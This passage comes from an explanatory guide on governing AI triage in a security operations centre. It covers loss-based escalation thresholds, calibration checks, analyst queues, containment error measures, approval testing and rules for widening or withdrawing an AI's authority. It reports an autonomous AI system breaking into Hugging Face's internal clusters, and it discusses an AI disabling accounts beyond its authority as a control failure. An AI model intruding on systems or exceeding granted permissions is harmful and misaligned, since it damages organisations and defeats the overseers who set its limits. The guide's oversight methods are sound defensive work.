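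$$(1-p)\,L_{\text{false}} < p\,L_{\text{miss}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{L_{\text{false}}}{L_{\text{false}} + L_{\text{miss}}}$$

The units don't matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. The invented SOC might use these figures.

| Decision | Loss from acting wrongly | Loss from failing to act | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate a case | 1 | 99 | 1% |
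| Isolate a laptop | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Isolate a critical server | 150 | 100 | 60% |

Failing to isolate a critical server during an attack carries a net loss of only 100 units, about the same as for a laptop, because isolating the server causes an outage even when the attack is real. If the attack would do 250 units of damage and the outage would do 150, the net loss from failing to act is the difference.

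At a 50% chance of an attack, below the 60% threshold for full isolation, the SOC might still block the server's connections to the internet. Blocking costs 30 and prevents 100 of the 250 units of damage, so it is better than doing nothing once the chance of an attack is above 30%. Full isolation would then cost an additional 120 and prevent an additional 150, so it becomes worthwhile only above 80%. With the milder option available, the SOC should therefore act sooner and isolate the server less often.

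All these losses are guesses, but rough guesses are often good enough. Halving the laptop's $L_{\text{miss}}$ raises its threshold from 5% to about 10%, which doesn't change the decision for a case with a 40% chance of being an attack.

A case can stay above the 1% threshold even after two safe reputation ratings. In the earlier example of the accounts clerk's foreign login, one safe rating left a 3.6% chance of an attack, and a second, independent one would have left 1.2%. Both exceed the threshold, so the AI should have escalated the case at 2:11 instead of calling it harmless. The analyst escalated it at 2:40, 29 minutes late.

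The threshold should apply to everything known about a case, not to each alert separately. If an alert has a 0.1% chance of belonging to an attack and a suspicious sign triples the odds, the chance is still only 0.3%. Three independent signs of that strength raise it to 2.6%. An analyst who saw each sign in a separate alert would close all three alerts.

Something similar happened at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI system broke in and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend in July 2026. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack, says in a post for SANS that the early probes were low-confidence signals that individually fell below escalation thresholds. The company's AI-assisted triage exposed the attack by correlating signals. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so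 that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that weekend escalation had been too slow, though the company does not say by how much.

### Whether the AI's probabilities can be trusted

The formula only works if the AI's probabilities are calibrated, meaning about 5% of the alerts it rates at 5% are attacks, about 60% of those it rates at 60%, and so on. A SOC can check this by grouping alerts by the AI's probability and comparing each group with reference verdicts. The next table gives invented results.

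| AI's average stated probability | Alerts reviewed | Attacks found | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| 5% | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| 60% | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

This AI is overconfident in both directions. If the SOC isolates critical servers whenever the AI gives a 60% probability of an attack, it will act on cases with only a 35% chance of being attacks. Alerts the AI rates as almost certainly harmless are attacks just often enough to meet the threshold for escalation. The SOC can keep using the AI if it replaces each stated probability with the observed share of attacks among alerts with that rating. This also works for an AI that gives its confidence in words, because the SOC can count how often "high confidence" judgments are right.

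Calibration matters most near the thresholds, but the lowest threshold is the hardest to check. For example, if 3 of 300 alerts are attacks, the true share of attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

Like precision, calibration depends on the base rate. If half the cases in a test set were attacks, evidence that correctly indicated a 60% chance of an attack there would indicate only about a 1.5% chance in a queue where 1% of alerts are attacks. A SOC that relied on the test-set figure could shut down a server over an alert that was very unlikely to be an attack.

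Good calibration is not enough either. In the invented SOC, an AI that gave every alert a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which alerts to escalate.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested the effect of accounting for both calibration and unequal losses in decisions. They trained two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, on a public set of network traffic records and treated each test record as an alert. They weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for escalating an alert at an attack probability of 1/11, or about 9.1%. They compared three escalation rules.

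| Classifier | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw score of at least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score of at least 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated score of at least 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw score of at least 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
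| Random forest | Raw score of at least 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated score of at least 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Compared with the 50% rule, the third rule cut missed attacks by 90% for one classifier and 99.7% for the other, while false alarms rose by half or slightly more. Total cost fell by factors of about 6 and 15, a large improvement but less than the "orders of magnitude" in the abstract.

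The experiment cannot show how much of this came from calibration, because the threshold changed at the same time and a 9.1% threshold was not tested on raw scores. The third rule also had a safety override to escalate highly uncertain alerts that fell below the threshold. The override had no effect, because it covered only scores between 45% and 55%, which were already far above 9.1%. The experiment also did not compare these rules with escalating every alert, which would have missed nothing.

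Chowdhury and Tanvir describe the three rules as different interfaces for analysts, but no analysts took part. The 70% rule stands for people who see a raw score and trust it too much, and the third rule assumes that people always follow the recommendation. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a study with 40 participants to test how people behave. Until someone runs it, the result supports using a threshold based on losses but offers little evidence about how to display confidence.

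### Full queues and late reviews

A 1% threshold produces many escalations, and senior analysts have to read them all. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations, assumes that a medium-severity alert takes 30 minutes in total, 15 of them from more senior staff, and a high-severity alert takes 60 minutes, 54 of them from more senior staff. These are rough estimates from operational experience, not measurements.

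If 40 of the invented SOC's 50 daily escalations are medium and 10 are high, they need 19 hours of senior time a day, or about 23 minutes each. With one senior analyst on duty around the clock, utilisation (the share of available time spent on this work) is 79%. There seem to be five hours to spare, but cases will still wait, because they arrive at uneven intervals and some take much longer than others. Kingman's approximation estimates the average wait:

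$$\text{wait} \approx \frac{u}{1-u} \times \frac{c_a^2 + c_s^2}{2} \times t$$

Here *u* is utilisation and *t* is the average review time. The terms $c_a$ and $c_s$ measure variation in the time between cases and in review time, respectively, as the standard deviation divided by the average. The table sets both to 1, a common assumption when cases arrive at random and review times vary widely.

| Escalations a day | Utilisation | Average wait for senior review |
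|---|---|---|
| 44 | 70% | 52 minutes |
| 50 | 79% | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 57 | 90% | 3 hours 31 minutes |
| 60 | 95% | 7 hours 13 minutes |

Going from 50 escalations a day to 60 makes the wait five times as long. Senior analysts can take high-severity cases first, but then the others wait even longer, and an attack rated too low may wait longest.

The harm from an unnecessary escalation therefore depends on how long the queue is. At 50 escalations a day, one more adds about nine minutes to the wait for each of the others. At 57 a day, one more adds about 45 minutes. The $L_{\text{false}}$ of 1 in the escalation example only holds while the queue is short. A SOC can hire another senior analyst or state a higher threshold for busy periods. Either is better than leaving tired analysts to raise the threshold without telling anyone.

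Brigida says that when a team passes about 70% of capacity, "work time increases and decision quality decreases precipitously", and he refers to the Kingman equation. The equation predicts only waiting time, so it doesn't support the claim about decision quality. It also has no turning point at 70%, since the wait grows smoothly, by a factor of 1.6 between 60% and 70% utilisation and 1.7 between 70% and 80%.

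An older Expel article, *What "I Love Lucy" teaches us about SOC performance* (Peters, 2018), applies the equation more carefully but gets its example wrong. Peters calculates a wait of 9.47 minutes at 70% utilisation for alerts that arrive every ten minutes and take two minutes each. Two minutes' work every ten minutes is 20% utilisation, and the wait would be about one minute.

Expel's other articles treat 70% as part of a range or as a planning target, not as a point where performance suddenly drops. *What are some leading indicators that predict SOC performance?* calls 70–80% optimal for most operations and 80–90% a warning zone. *Stressed SOC?* uses 70% as a staffing target, mainly to avoid burnout. Its example also shows that the percentage depends on which hours are used as the denominator. Ten analysts have 400 hours a week, the 70% target allows 280, and the team works 240. The article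 reports 86% utilisation because it divides by the 280-hour target, but dividing by the full 400 hours gives 60%.

Some evidence supports the general idea that decisions get worse under pressure. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines the decline as an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus her accuracy later on. But it cites only analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports, which cannot establish a threshold. The 70% figure is a sensible allowance for surges in work, but none of these sources shows that accuracy drops at that level.

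A SOC can test the claim on its own records. Reviewers could compare the share of required checks that analysts completed in quiet and busy hours, since wrong closures are too rare to compare. With 300 required checks sampled from each period, the margin of error on the difference would be about six or seven percentage points. The comparison should use the same types of alert, because an attack can both fill the queue and make the cases harder.

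### Measuring containment

Judging containment requires more measures than judging escalation because containment affects people outside the SOC. The figures below are for an invented quarter in which the SOC took 200 containment actions.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrongful actions | 30 (15%) |
| Users and services affected by them | 41 users, 2 services |
| Time to reverse | Median 50 minutes, longest 62 hours |
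| Failed reversals | 3 of 30 |
| Actions beyond authority | 1 |
| Harm from waiting | 4 attacks that spread before the SOC acted |

An action is wrongful if the reference verdict is that the activity was harmless. The SOC should also record how many of the 30 actions were taken when the evidence available at the time put the chance of an attack below the threshold for acting. If the SOC isolates laptops at a 5% chance of an attack, many of them will turn out to be clean, but it would be a mistake to stop isolating them.

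The median time to reverse does not show the worst case, a laptop that the SOC isolated on a Friday evening and released on Monday morning. The time to reverse also affects the threshold for isolation. Suppose the loss of 5 for wrongly isolating a laptop assumes that the user gets it back within an hour. If the user waits twelve hours and the loss grows in proportion, the loss is 60 and the threshold rises from 5% to 39%.

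The time taken to reverse a containment action should be measured to when the user can work again, not when someone clicks "release". A reversal fails if the software reports success but the user is still locked out, or if she regains her account but not her access to the payment system. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, analysts can see automatic and manual actions in one place and release accounts and devices after investigating. Those records show when actions were taken, but the SOC has to ask users whether the release worked.

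An action that exceeds the AI's authority counts as a control failure even if it stops an attack. For example, if the AI is allowed to disable ordinary accounts but not administrators' accounts, and it disables an administrator's account, the control has failed and the next such action may be wrong.

Harm from waiting is the easiest to leave out, because nobody complains when the SOC acts too late. Responders can estimate it by listing what the attacker did after the evidence crossed the containment threshold. In the clerk's case, the list would include the files the attacker copied before the analyst disabled the account at 2:46.

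### Documented cases of wrongful blocking

Automated defences have locked out legitimate users. In April 2025, Microsoft's Entra account system blocked staff at many organisations because their passwords had supposedly leaked. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* quotes Microsoft as admitting it had "inadvertently generated security alerts for customers". Microsoft support said the company had been storing some login tokens by mistake, and that cancelling them triggered the alerts.

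*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a lockout from the user's side. The writer was locked out on a Saturday morning and reset his password to get back in, although he suspected a false positive. Microsoft's service health page showed no problem, and the company's statement dated the alerts to Sunday, a day after he was blocked. Neither article gives the number of accounts affected.

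The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2026-03-30* (2026) is the most useful record for measuring reversals. It describes a firewall update whose new rules blocked legitimate requests and stopped prison and probation staff from logging in. Engineers began the update at 7:11 and learned of the problem at 8:56 from messages between other teams. They began to undo the update at 9:14 and finished at 9:43, and developers confirmed at 9:49 that the excess blocking had stopped. Nearly two hours passed before the engineers knew of the problem, and they reversed the update within an hour of finding out. Testing had revealed one of the two faults, but the fix was inadequate.

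Abnormal AI, which sells AI email security, has reported two errors in its service. Its *Email Detection Service Degradation* (2026) says that a fault on 28 April may have caused the service to flag legitimate emails for more than seven hours. The notice gives an end time an hour later than its own posting time, so one of the times must be wrong. In May, the service acted against legitimate emails for about three hours before engineers disabled the faulty rule. IsDown's *Emails Incorrectly Remediated* (2026), a copy of the May notice on an outage-tracking site, lists the incident as lasting "less than a minute", so outage times compiled from that site would leave out almost all of its duration.

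Two other cases of wrongly blocked traffic also came from faulty rules rather than AI judgements. Palo Alto Networks' *Content 9104 Pulled Out* (2026) attributes blocked customer traffic to an attack signature that matched ordinary computer names. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* reports that 3 to 4 requests in every 100,000 were wrongly blocked because emergency protections had stayed in place too long. An expiry date on each containment action would reduce that problem.

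None of these cases involves an AI that investigated an alert, judged it malicious and contained the wrong person or computer. They show how such errors are discovered and how long they take to reverse, but not how often AI makes them. Official figures on that do not seem to exist.

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption feature isolates devices and disables accounts. In its overview of the feature, Microsoft claims, based on production data, that it keeps the precision of these containment actions at 99% or higher, but it gives no counts of actions or errors. An overall figure can also hide a higher error rate on critical systems. For example, if 10 of 1,000 actions were wrong and 20 of the 1,000 involved critical servers, up to half of those 20 could have been mistakes.

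### Approval before an action and supervision after it

A SOC can require a person to approve each containment action, or let the AI act while a person watches and reverses its mistakes. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos says some decisions need direct approval while others need only supervision. He wants a person to be able to stop anything that could affect essential systems, and recommends reviewing the AI's past decisions closely during the first 90 to 180 days.

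Approval prevents some wrong actions, but it delays all the right ones and stops a few of them. The SOC can compare these effects using the losses from the threshold examples. Suppose that, for each kind of action, the AI proposes 100 and 80 are right. Approvers take 20 minutes on average, stop 15 of the 20 wrong actions, and reject one right action. During those 20 minutes, a real attack does 2 units of damage from a laptop and 10 from a critical server.

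| Effect of requiring approval | Laptop | Critical server |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by stopping 15 wrong actions | 75 | 2,250 |
| Lost by rejecting 1 right action | 95 | 100 |
| Lost by delaying the other 79 | 158 | 790 |
| **Net effect** | **−178** | **+1,360** |

Requiring approval before isolation is worthwhile for the server but harmful for the laptop. For the laptop, it would be harmful even if approvers answered instantly, because their single mistaken rejection does more damage than all the wrong isolations they prevent. For the server, approval stops being worthwhile if it takes longer than about 54 minutes, which could easily happen at night.

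The answer also depends on how often the AI is right. If approvers perform equally well in other respects, requiring approval for servers does more harm than good once more than about 91% of the AI's proposals are right. Microsoft's 99% would favour letting the AI act first if it applied to a particular organisation's servers, but the SOC would need its own server figures to know whether it does.

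Damage seldom builds up as steadily as this calculation assumes. In one attack that Microsoft describes, the intruders tried to encrypt devices about half an hour after their activity began. Microsoft's software had already contained the account they were using, and the devices it protected were not encrypted. A 20-minute approval might have been quick enough, but only if the AI had proposed containment within the first ten minutes. A SOC should therefore record how many approvals arrived before the attacker's next step, as well as the average approval time. Cyber Security News repeats a claim that Microsoft's system halts ransomware in three minutes on average, but gives no method or error rate.

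Some delays occur because the person on shift doesn't know who may shut a system down, not because of poor judgement. Lee recommends settling that authority in advance. A SOC can also combine the two arrangements by letting the AI take a mild, reversible step at once but requiring it to ask a person before going further. Bugal's examples of such first steps are stopping a suspicious process from spreading and preventing a user from opening new sessions. Microsoft puts a time limit on automatic isolation, so it ends even if nobody reviews it.

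Approval only prevents errors if the approver checks the proposed action. A record of 196 approvals out of 200 doesn't show whether this happened, for the same reasons that a low override rate doesn't. The SOC can start by looking through the timestamps for approvals that came after the action, or several that came within a few seconds of each other. It should find out whether the software goes ahead when nobody answers. If it does so after ten minutes, the result is much the same whether the approver reviewed the request carefully or was asleep. The approver also needs to know which services depend on the server, to weigh the disruption containment would cause against the probability of an attack.

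The best test is to plant some proposed actions that a careful approver should reject, with the software set so that approving them has no effect. If approvers reject 14 of 20, they are stopping about 70% of wrong actions, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 88%. The SOC can use that share in the calculation above in place of the assumed 15 in 20. For servers, at the same speed and with the same single mistaken rejection, approval would still be worthwhile if approvers stopped only 6 of the 20 wrong actions. If they stopped 5, the delay would do more harm than the prevented errors would have done.

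Supervision after the action needs a similar test, since a supervisor who never reviews actions catches no more mistakes than an approver who accepts every request. The SOC can isolate a spare laptop without a valid reason, not tell the shift, and time how long it takes someone to notice and release it.

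## Deciding how much the AI may do alone

A SOC can use the results of its checks to decide how much authority to give the AI for each type of alert. Few managers will read each check's results separately, so the invented SOC puts the main ones on one page each quarter.

### A one-page scorecard

Each row pairs a speed or volume figure with an error it could hide. The error figures mostly come from the earlier worked examples, and the times are invented.

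| Speed or volume | Error it could conceal | Cases reviewed | Result and 95% range | Owner of the error figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to close an alert: 4 minutes, down from 25 | Wrong closures | 600 of 40,500 closures | About 45, with an upper limit of about 420 | Review lead |
| Alerts escalated: 4,500 of 45,000 | Missed escalations | The same 600 closures | 2% of higher-risk closures (0.7–4.3%), 0.3% of others (0.01–1.8%) | Head of incident response |
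| Median time to contain an attack: 6 minutes | Wrongful containment | All 200 actions | 15% (10–21%) | Head of IT services |
| Average time to verify an AI verdict: 8 minutes | AI errors that analysts accept | 30 seeded AI errors | 30% (15–49%) | Training lead |

The shift manager owns the speed figures, and people who gain nothing from speed own the error figures. The head of IT services is a good owner for the wrongful containment figures because her staff take the calls from locked-out users.

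Reviewers identify wrong closures and missed escalations in the same 600 reviews, but they judge wrong closures with hindsight and missed escalations on the evidence saved at the time. Missed escalations are more common, so they usually give an earlier sign that the AI has started closing alerts too readily.

WWT, a technology reseller, also recommends balancing speed measures with quality measures. It compares speed measures to airlines' punctuality figures, in which a plane departs on time if it leaves the gate on schedule, even if it then sits on the tarmac for 45 minutes. Looking at speed and quality together can also help a team decide what to change. Forrester, for example, reads fast detection with low accuracy as a sign that a team has time to wait for more context. If the invented SOC found too many wrong closures, it could let the AI take a few more minutes on each alert and still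 close alerts much faster than before.

### The hours the checks consume

The checks behind the scorecard take analysts' time, which the SOC should subtract from the time the AI saves.

| Check, per quarter | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Blind review of closures | 600 alerts, two 15-minute reviews each | 300 |
| Settling reviewers' disagreements | 30 alerts, 30 minutes each | 15 |
| Seeded attacks | 50 cases, two hours to write and 30 minutes to work | 125 |
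| Seeded AI errors | 30 cases, the same | 75 |
| Review of containment | 200 actions, two 15-minute reviews each | 100 |
| Reconstruction test | 50 records, including marking | 15 |
| Preparing the scorecard | | 20 |
| **Total** | | **650** |

Analysts also spend time checking the AI during ordinary work. In the 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues propose a measure called net investigation velocity (NIV), which includes this time:

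$$\text{NIV} = \frac{T_{\text{manual}}}{T_{\text{infer}} + T_{\text{verify}} + T_{\text{switch}} + T_{\text{residual}}}$$

NIV is the time an investigation takes by hand divided by the sum of the time the AI takes to answer, the time to verify its answer, the time lost switching between tools, and the time for the work that remains. The AI saves time only if NIV is above 1.

Suppose the invented SOC's analysts see the AI's verdict on 9,000 alerts a quarter. Each alert would take 20 minutes by hand. With the AI, an analyst waits 1 minute, verifies for 8, loses 1 to switching and works for 6 more, so NIV is 20/16, or 1.25. A vendor that left out verification and switching would report 20/7, or nearly 3.

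The AI closes the other 36,000 alerts alone, which saves 3,000 hours if each would have taken an analyst five minutes. The whole calculation is then:

| | Hours per quarter |
|---|---|
| Claimed saving on alerts the AI closes alone | 3,000 |
| Claimed saving on alerts analysts decide | 1,950 |
| Verification and switching | −1,350 |
| Checks behind the scorecard | −650 |
| **Net saving** | **2,950** |

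The AI therefore saves the work of about six full-time analysts, rather than the claimed ten. That is still a large saving, but it depends on the SOC's size. A SOC with 50 alerts a day would save 360 hours but need about 560 for the scorecard checks, because most of the samples would have to be just as large. A SOC of that size needs quicker checks and should draw weaker conclusions from them.

### Setting an acceptable loss of recall

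Before a SOC lets an AI take over a decision, it should state how much recall it is willing to lose. If it sets this limit after seeing the results, it will be tempted to accept whatever loss they show.

For this kind of question, medical researchers use non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should be the smallest difference that matters in practice, which researchers can find by asking expert clinicians and patients. A SOC can ask its incident responders and the people whose systems an attack would disrupt.

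Medical practice offers little guidance on how large the margin should be. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found 58 trials whose margin was a difference in percentages. The median margin was 8 percentage points, and the middle half ranged from 3 to 10. The effect of a given margin also depends on baseline recall. If baseline recall is 80%, losing 3 points raises the share of missed attacks from 20% to 23%, an increase of 15%. If baseline recall is 95%, the same loss raises the share from 5% to 8%, an increase of 60%.

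*Comparison of two blunt dissection sheath insertion techniques*, a medical trial of two ways to place a catheter, shows how to justify a margin. The researchers estimated from earlier work that the standard technique improved success by at least 10 points. They required the new technique to preserve half of that benefit, which gave a 5-point margin, and confirmed the margin with a panel of five experts.

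The invented SOC can start from its net saving of 2,950 hours. It earlier treated a missed attack as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, which takes half an hour, so each missed attack counts as about 50 lost hours. With roughly 500 attack alerts a quarter, each point of recall lost counts as about 250 hours. A 12-point loss would wipe out the net saving. A 10-point margin therefore leaves very little benefit, while a 3-point loss would reduce the saving by about 750 hours.

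The sample size depends on the margin. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives the usual formula for two independent groups of equal size. With a one-sided test it is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[p_C(1-p_C) + p_T(1-p_T)\right]}{(D - \Delta)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of malicious cases in each group, $p_C$ and $p_T$ are recall without and with the AI, *D* is the expected difference between them, and Δ is the margin. The two *z* values set the risks of error. A one-sided 5% significance level gives 1.645 and 80% power gives 0.842. This means that an AI exactly at the margin would pass 5% of the time, and one as good as the baseline would pass 80% of the time. If recall is 80% in both groups, *D* is zero and a 3-point margin requires

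$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.16 + 0.16)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

The next table compares three margins, assuming 500 attack alerts a quarter.

| Margin | Malicious cases in each group | Extra missed attacks allowed per quarter | Time to collect both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | about 2,200 | 15 | about 9 quarters |
| 5 points | about 790 | 25 | about 3 quarters |
| 10 points | about 200 | 50 | less than 1 quarter |

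Even these times are optimistic, because they hold only if reviewers find every attack among the closed alerts. The vendor would also probably replace the AI several times over nine quarters.

The simple formula is accurate enough for planning. For 90% success in both groups and a 5-point margin, it gives 445 cases per group, while the trial-planning program *artbin* gives 457. The assumption that the AI is as good as the baseline matters much more than the choice of formula. If the AI's true recall is 79%, against a baseline of 80%, a test with a 3-point margin needs about 5,000 cases per group, because the AI's recall is only two points above the lowest acceptable level.

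Once the results are in, the SOC calculates a one-sided 95% lower limit for the difference in recall. With a 3-point margin, the AI passes if that limit is above −3. Finding no significant difference is not enough to pass, as the wide interval in Microsoft's phishing trial showed.

### What a small SOC can do instead

A SOC can learn more from each attack if both arrangements judge the same cases. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* describes this design for two medical tests. The hypothetical SOC might run 100 saved attacks through both an old and a new version of its AI.

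| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version catches it** | 75 | 6 |
| **Old version misses it** | 4 | 15 |

Recall is 81% for the old version and 79% for the new one. The versions agree on 90 attacks, which contribute nothing to the difference and so add little uncertainty to it. The lower limit on the difference is about −7 points, so the new version passes a test that allows a 10-point drop but not one that allows only a 3-point drop.

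If the two recalls are equal and the versions disagree on a share ψ of attacks, the number of attacks needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\psi}{\Delta^2}$$

With 10% disagreement, the paired test needs about 690 attacks in total for a 3-point margin and about 60 for a 10-point margin. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the disagreement rate, ψ, which are 0 and 32% when both recalls are 80%. Even at 32%, the paired test needs about 2,200 attacks for a 3-point margin, half the total needed with two independent groups.

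Versions of an AI are easy to compare this way. Comparing the AI with people takes more care because an analyst who has already seen a case can't judge it afresh, so different analysts should judge the cases without the AI.

Seeded cases can supply the attacks a small SOC lacks. With 50 seeded cases and 10% disagreement, the SOC can test a margin of about 11 percentage points, but the calculation is rough because only about five cases would produce a disagreement. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a free tool for the two-group version of this calculation, warns that its approximations may not suit small samples.

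A small SOC can also claim less. It could report that the AI "escalated 45 of 50 seeded attacks of five known types" and add that it has not measured recall on real attacks. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) makes a claim that is too strong for its evidence. It tested a triage agent on six invented alerts, found perfect recall, against 0.75 for a set of fixed rules, and took this to indicate that such agents can reduce missed detections. A recall of 0.75 on six alerts means that the rules caught three of four attacks, so the agent caught only one more. Catching all four is compatible with a true recall of 40%.

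### The cases for wider autonomy and for human decisions

Ndichu and colleagues conclude in their survey that the evidence "does not yet support fully autonomous AI decision-making for security-critical SOC operations". Only 9 of the survey's 87 core studies used real SOC alerts or a working deployment, and members of the survey team had helped write four of those nine. The other 78 relied on public benchmarks, simulations or other limited evidence.

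This is mostly a lack of evidence, not evidence that autonomy fails. Only 20 of the 87 studies concern generative AI, and the search ended in April 2026, so the survey is a weak guide to the newest systems. One of the field studies reports 99.6% recall on the most critical class of alerts, but it covers a single organisation and outsiders can't examine its data.

The survey also says that production systems typically use an error budget that lets a filter suppress fewer than 2% of attacks. This is a much stricter standard than people met in Microsoft's trial, where analysts without AI missed about 21% of malicious emails. It is also hard to verify, because by the rule of three a SOC would need about 150 attacks without a miss. The survey cites measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, the invented SOC would see four or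 five attack alerts a quarter and take about eight years to collect 150.

Coverage is the best argument for wider autonomy. If a SOC never investigates 28% of its alerts, as Prophet's respondents reported, those alerts get no decision unless the AI makes one. In the invented SOC that would be 12,600 alerts a quarter. If 1% were attacks, an AI with 80% recall would find about 100 attacks that nobody would otherwise have looked for. Letting the AI start with these alerts poses little risk to the SOC's overall recall, as long as senior analysts have time for the extra escalations.

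An AI is also faster than a person and doesn't get tired at the end of a shift. But if it misunderstands a type of login, it repeats the mistake on every shift until somebody notices, whereas an analyst with the same misunderstanding makes mistakes only on her own shifts. Ndichu and colleagues credit people with contextual judgement and the ability to recognise threats unlike anything in the AI's training data. A repeated mistake would last longest in the cases that need those abilities.

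*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes general conditions for giving AI more autonomy, including that the action is reversible, that somebody has measured an independent way of checking it, and that there is too little time or too much volume for competent review. It says that alert triage already meets these conditions. That is too generous for closing alerts, because an analyst can reopen a closed alert only after realising that closing it was a mistake, and many SOCs have no independent check on their closures.

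It also argues that requiring approval for every action at high volume catches fewer errors than auditing a sample, because approvers become complacent. Microsoft's trial suggests that this would be true only if approvers were extremely complacent. Analysts who could see the AI's verdict still caught 54% of its missed attacks. Blind review of a random tenth of closures would catch about 8% of all errors, since reviewers catch 83% of the errors in the tenth they read. Sampling is still worth doing because it takes much less work and measures the error rate, but it leaves most individual errors uncorrected.

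### Rules for changing the AI's authority

A single level of autonomy would be too loose for some decisions and too strict for others. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for AI in hospitals, grants autonomy separately for each combination of task, version and setting. A SOC can do the same for each combination of alert type and action. These are example rules for the invented SOC.

| Alert type and action | AI's authority now | Widen it when | Reduce it when |
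|---|---|---|---|
| Reported phishing emails: closing | Closes alone | Already at the widest level | A paired test shows a loss of more than 10 points |
| Foreign logins, ordinary staff: closing | Recommends | It passes a 10-point paired test and 300 blind reviews find no wrong closure | Analysts accept more than half of seeded AI errors |
| Administrators' accounts: closing | Recommends after the analyst has decided | It passes a 3-point test | The AI closes one without an analyst |
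| Laptops: isolating | Acts alone, for one hour | A quarter passes with no failed reversals; the limit becomes four hours | Seven wrongful isolations occur in a week |
| Critical servers: isolating | Proposes, and a person approves | 32 proposals in a row are right | The AI isolates one without approval |

If a result meets neither condition, the AI's authority stays as it is. This will often happen because inconclusive tests will be common. The invented SOC cannot meet the 3-point test for administrators' accounts, so in practice a person will keep making those decisions. The SOC should say so openly and not lower the standard later just because nobody could meet it.

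The figure of 32 comes from the earlier calculation, which found that requiring approval for servers stops being worthwhile once more than about 91% of the AI's proposals are right. If the true share were 91%, a run of 32 correct proposals would happen about 5% of the time. If one proposal is wrong, the SOC needs 50 correct ones to reach the same 5%.

The weekly limit for laptops follows *Assured autonomy* (2025), which treats monitoring as a control that triggers responses agreed in advance and recommends calibrated alarms like those used in factory quality control. If wrongful isolations average 2.3 a week, they will reach the limit of seven by chance about once every two years. If the average doubles, the alarm will take five or six weeks to go off. A limit of five would catch the change sooner, but would also interrupt a healthy system several times a year.

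*Policy Cards* (2025) describes a way to write such rules so that software can enforce them. In its example, an AI that sorts patients must never diagnose or triage anyone without their vital signs, and breaking these rules triggers a plan to undo the deployment. The example also sets a target that clinicians judge 90% of escalations to be warranted. A SOC should be careful about using this target alone, because an AI can meet it by escalating only the most obvious attacks.

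Software limits are also more dependable than instructions to the AI. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) proposes a workflow in which the AI can plan a search of the logs but can't run it. A separate program checks the permissions and the amount of data requested, then runs a read-only query. The program also records blocked requests, which can show either that an analyst asked for too much or that the limits are stopping useful work.

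Withdrawing the AI's authority to close alerts alone requires a staffing plan. If the invented SOC withdrew that authority for all alerts, its analysts would have another 400 a day to read, or about 33 hours of work. They would soon be closing alerts without proper investigation. Withdrawing the authority for one alert type with 40 alerts a day would add a little over three hours of daily work, which is manageable.

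A gradual approach also suits analysts. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, describe how two researchers spent six months inside a company's SOC, building AI tools with its staff. The analysts were sceptical at first but became regular users as the tools improved in stages. As with the university's assistant, regular use is not evidence that the decisions are right.

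### Changes that require a new test

The AI earns its authority under particular conditions, and the SOC should retest it when those conditions change.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version or new instructions | Run the saved attacks through both versions, then compare verdicts on live alerts with the new ones hidden |
| New, changed or lost data source | Repeat the seeded cases that depend on that source |
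| New attack type | Seed at least ten examples, and let the AI only recommend until it has passed |
| Changed detection rule or business software | Blind-review 100 recent closures of the affected type |
| New screen layout or style of explanation | Repeat the seeded AI errors with analysts |

Vendors may update a hosted model without warning, so a SOC should ask for a contract that requires notice and lets it keep the old version while it tests the new one. The SOC needs its own test even if the vendor's other customers get good results. Ndichu and colleagues report that models trained in one SOC consistently fail to generalise to others, and only one of the 87 core studies they reviewed tested a system in more than one environment.

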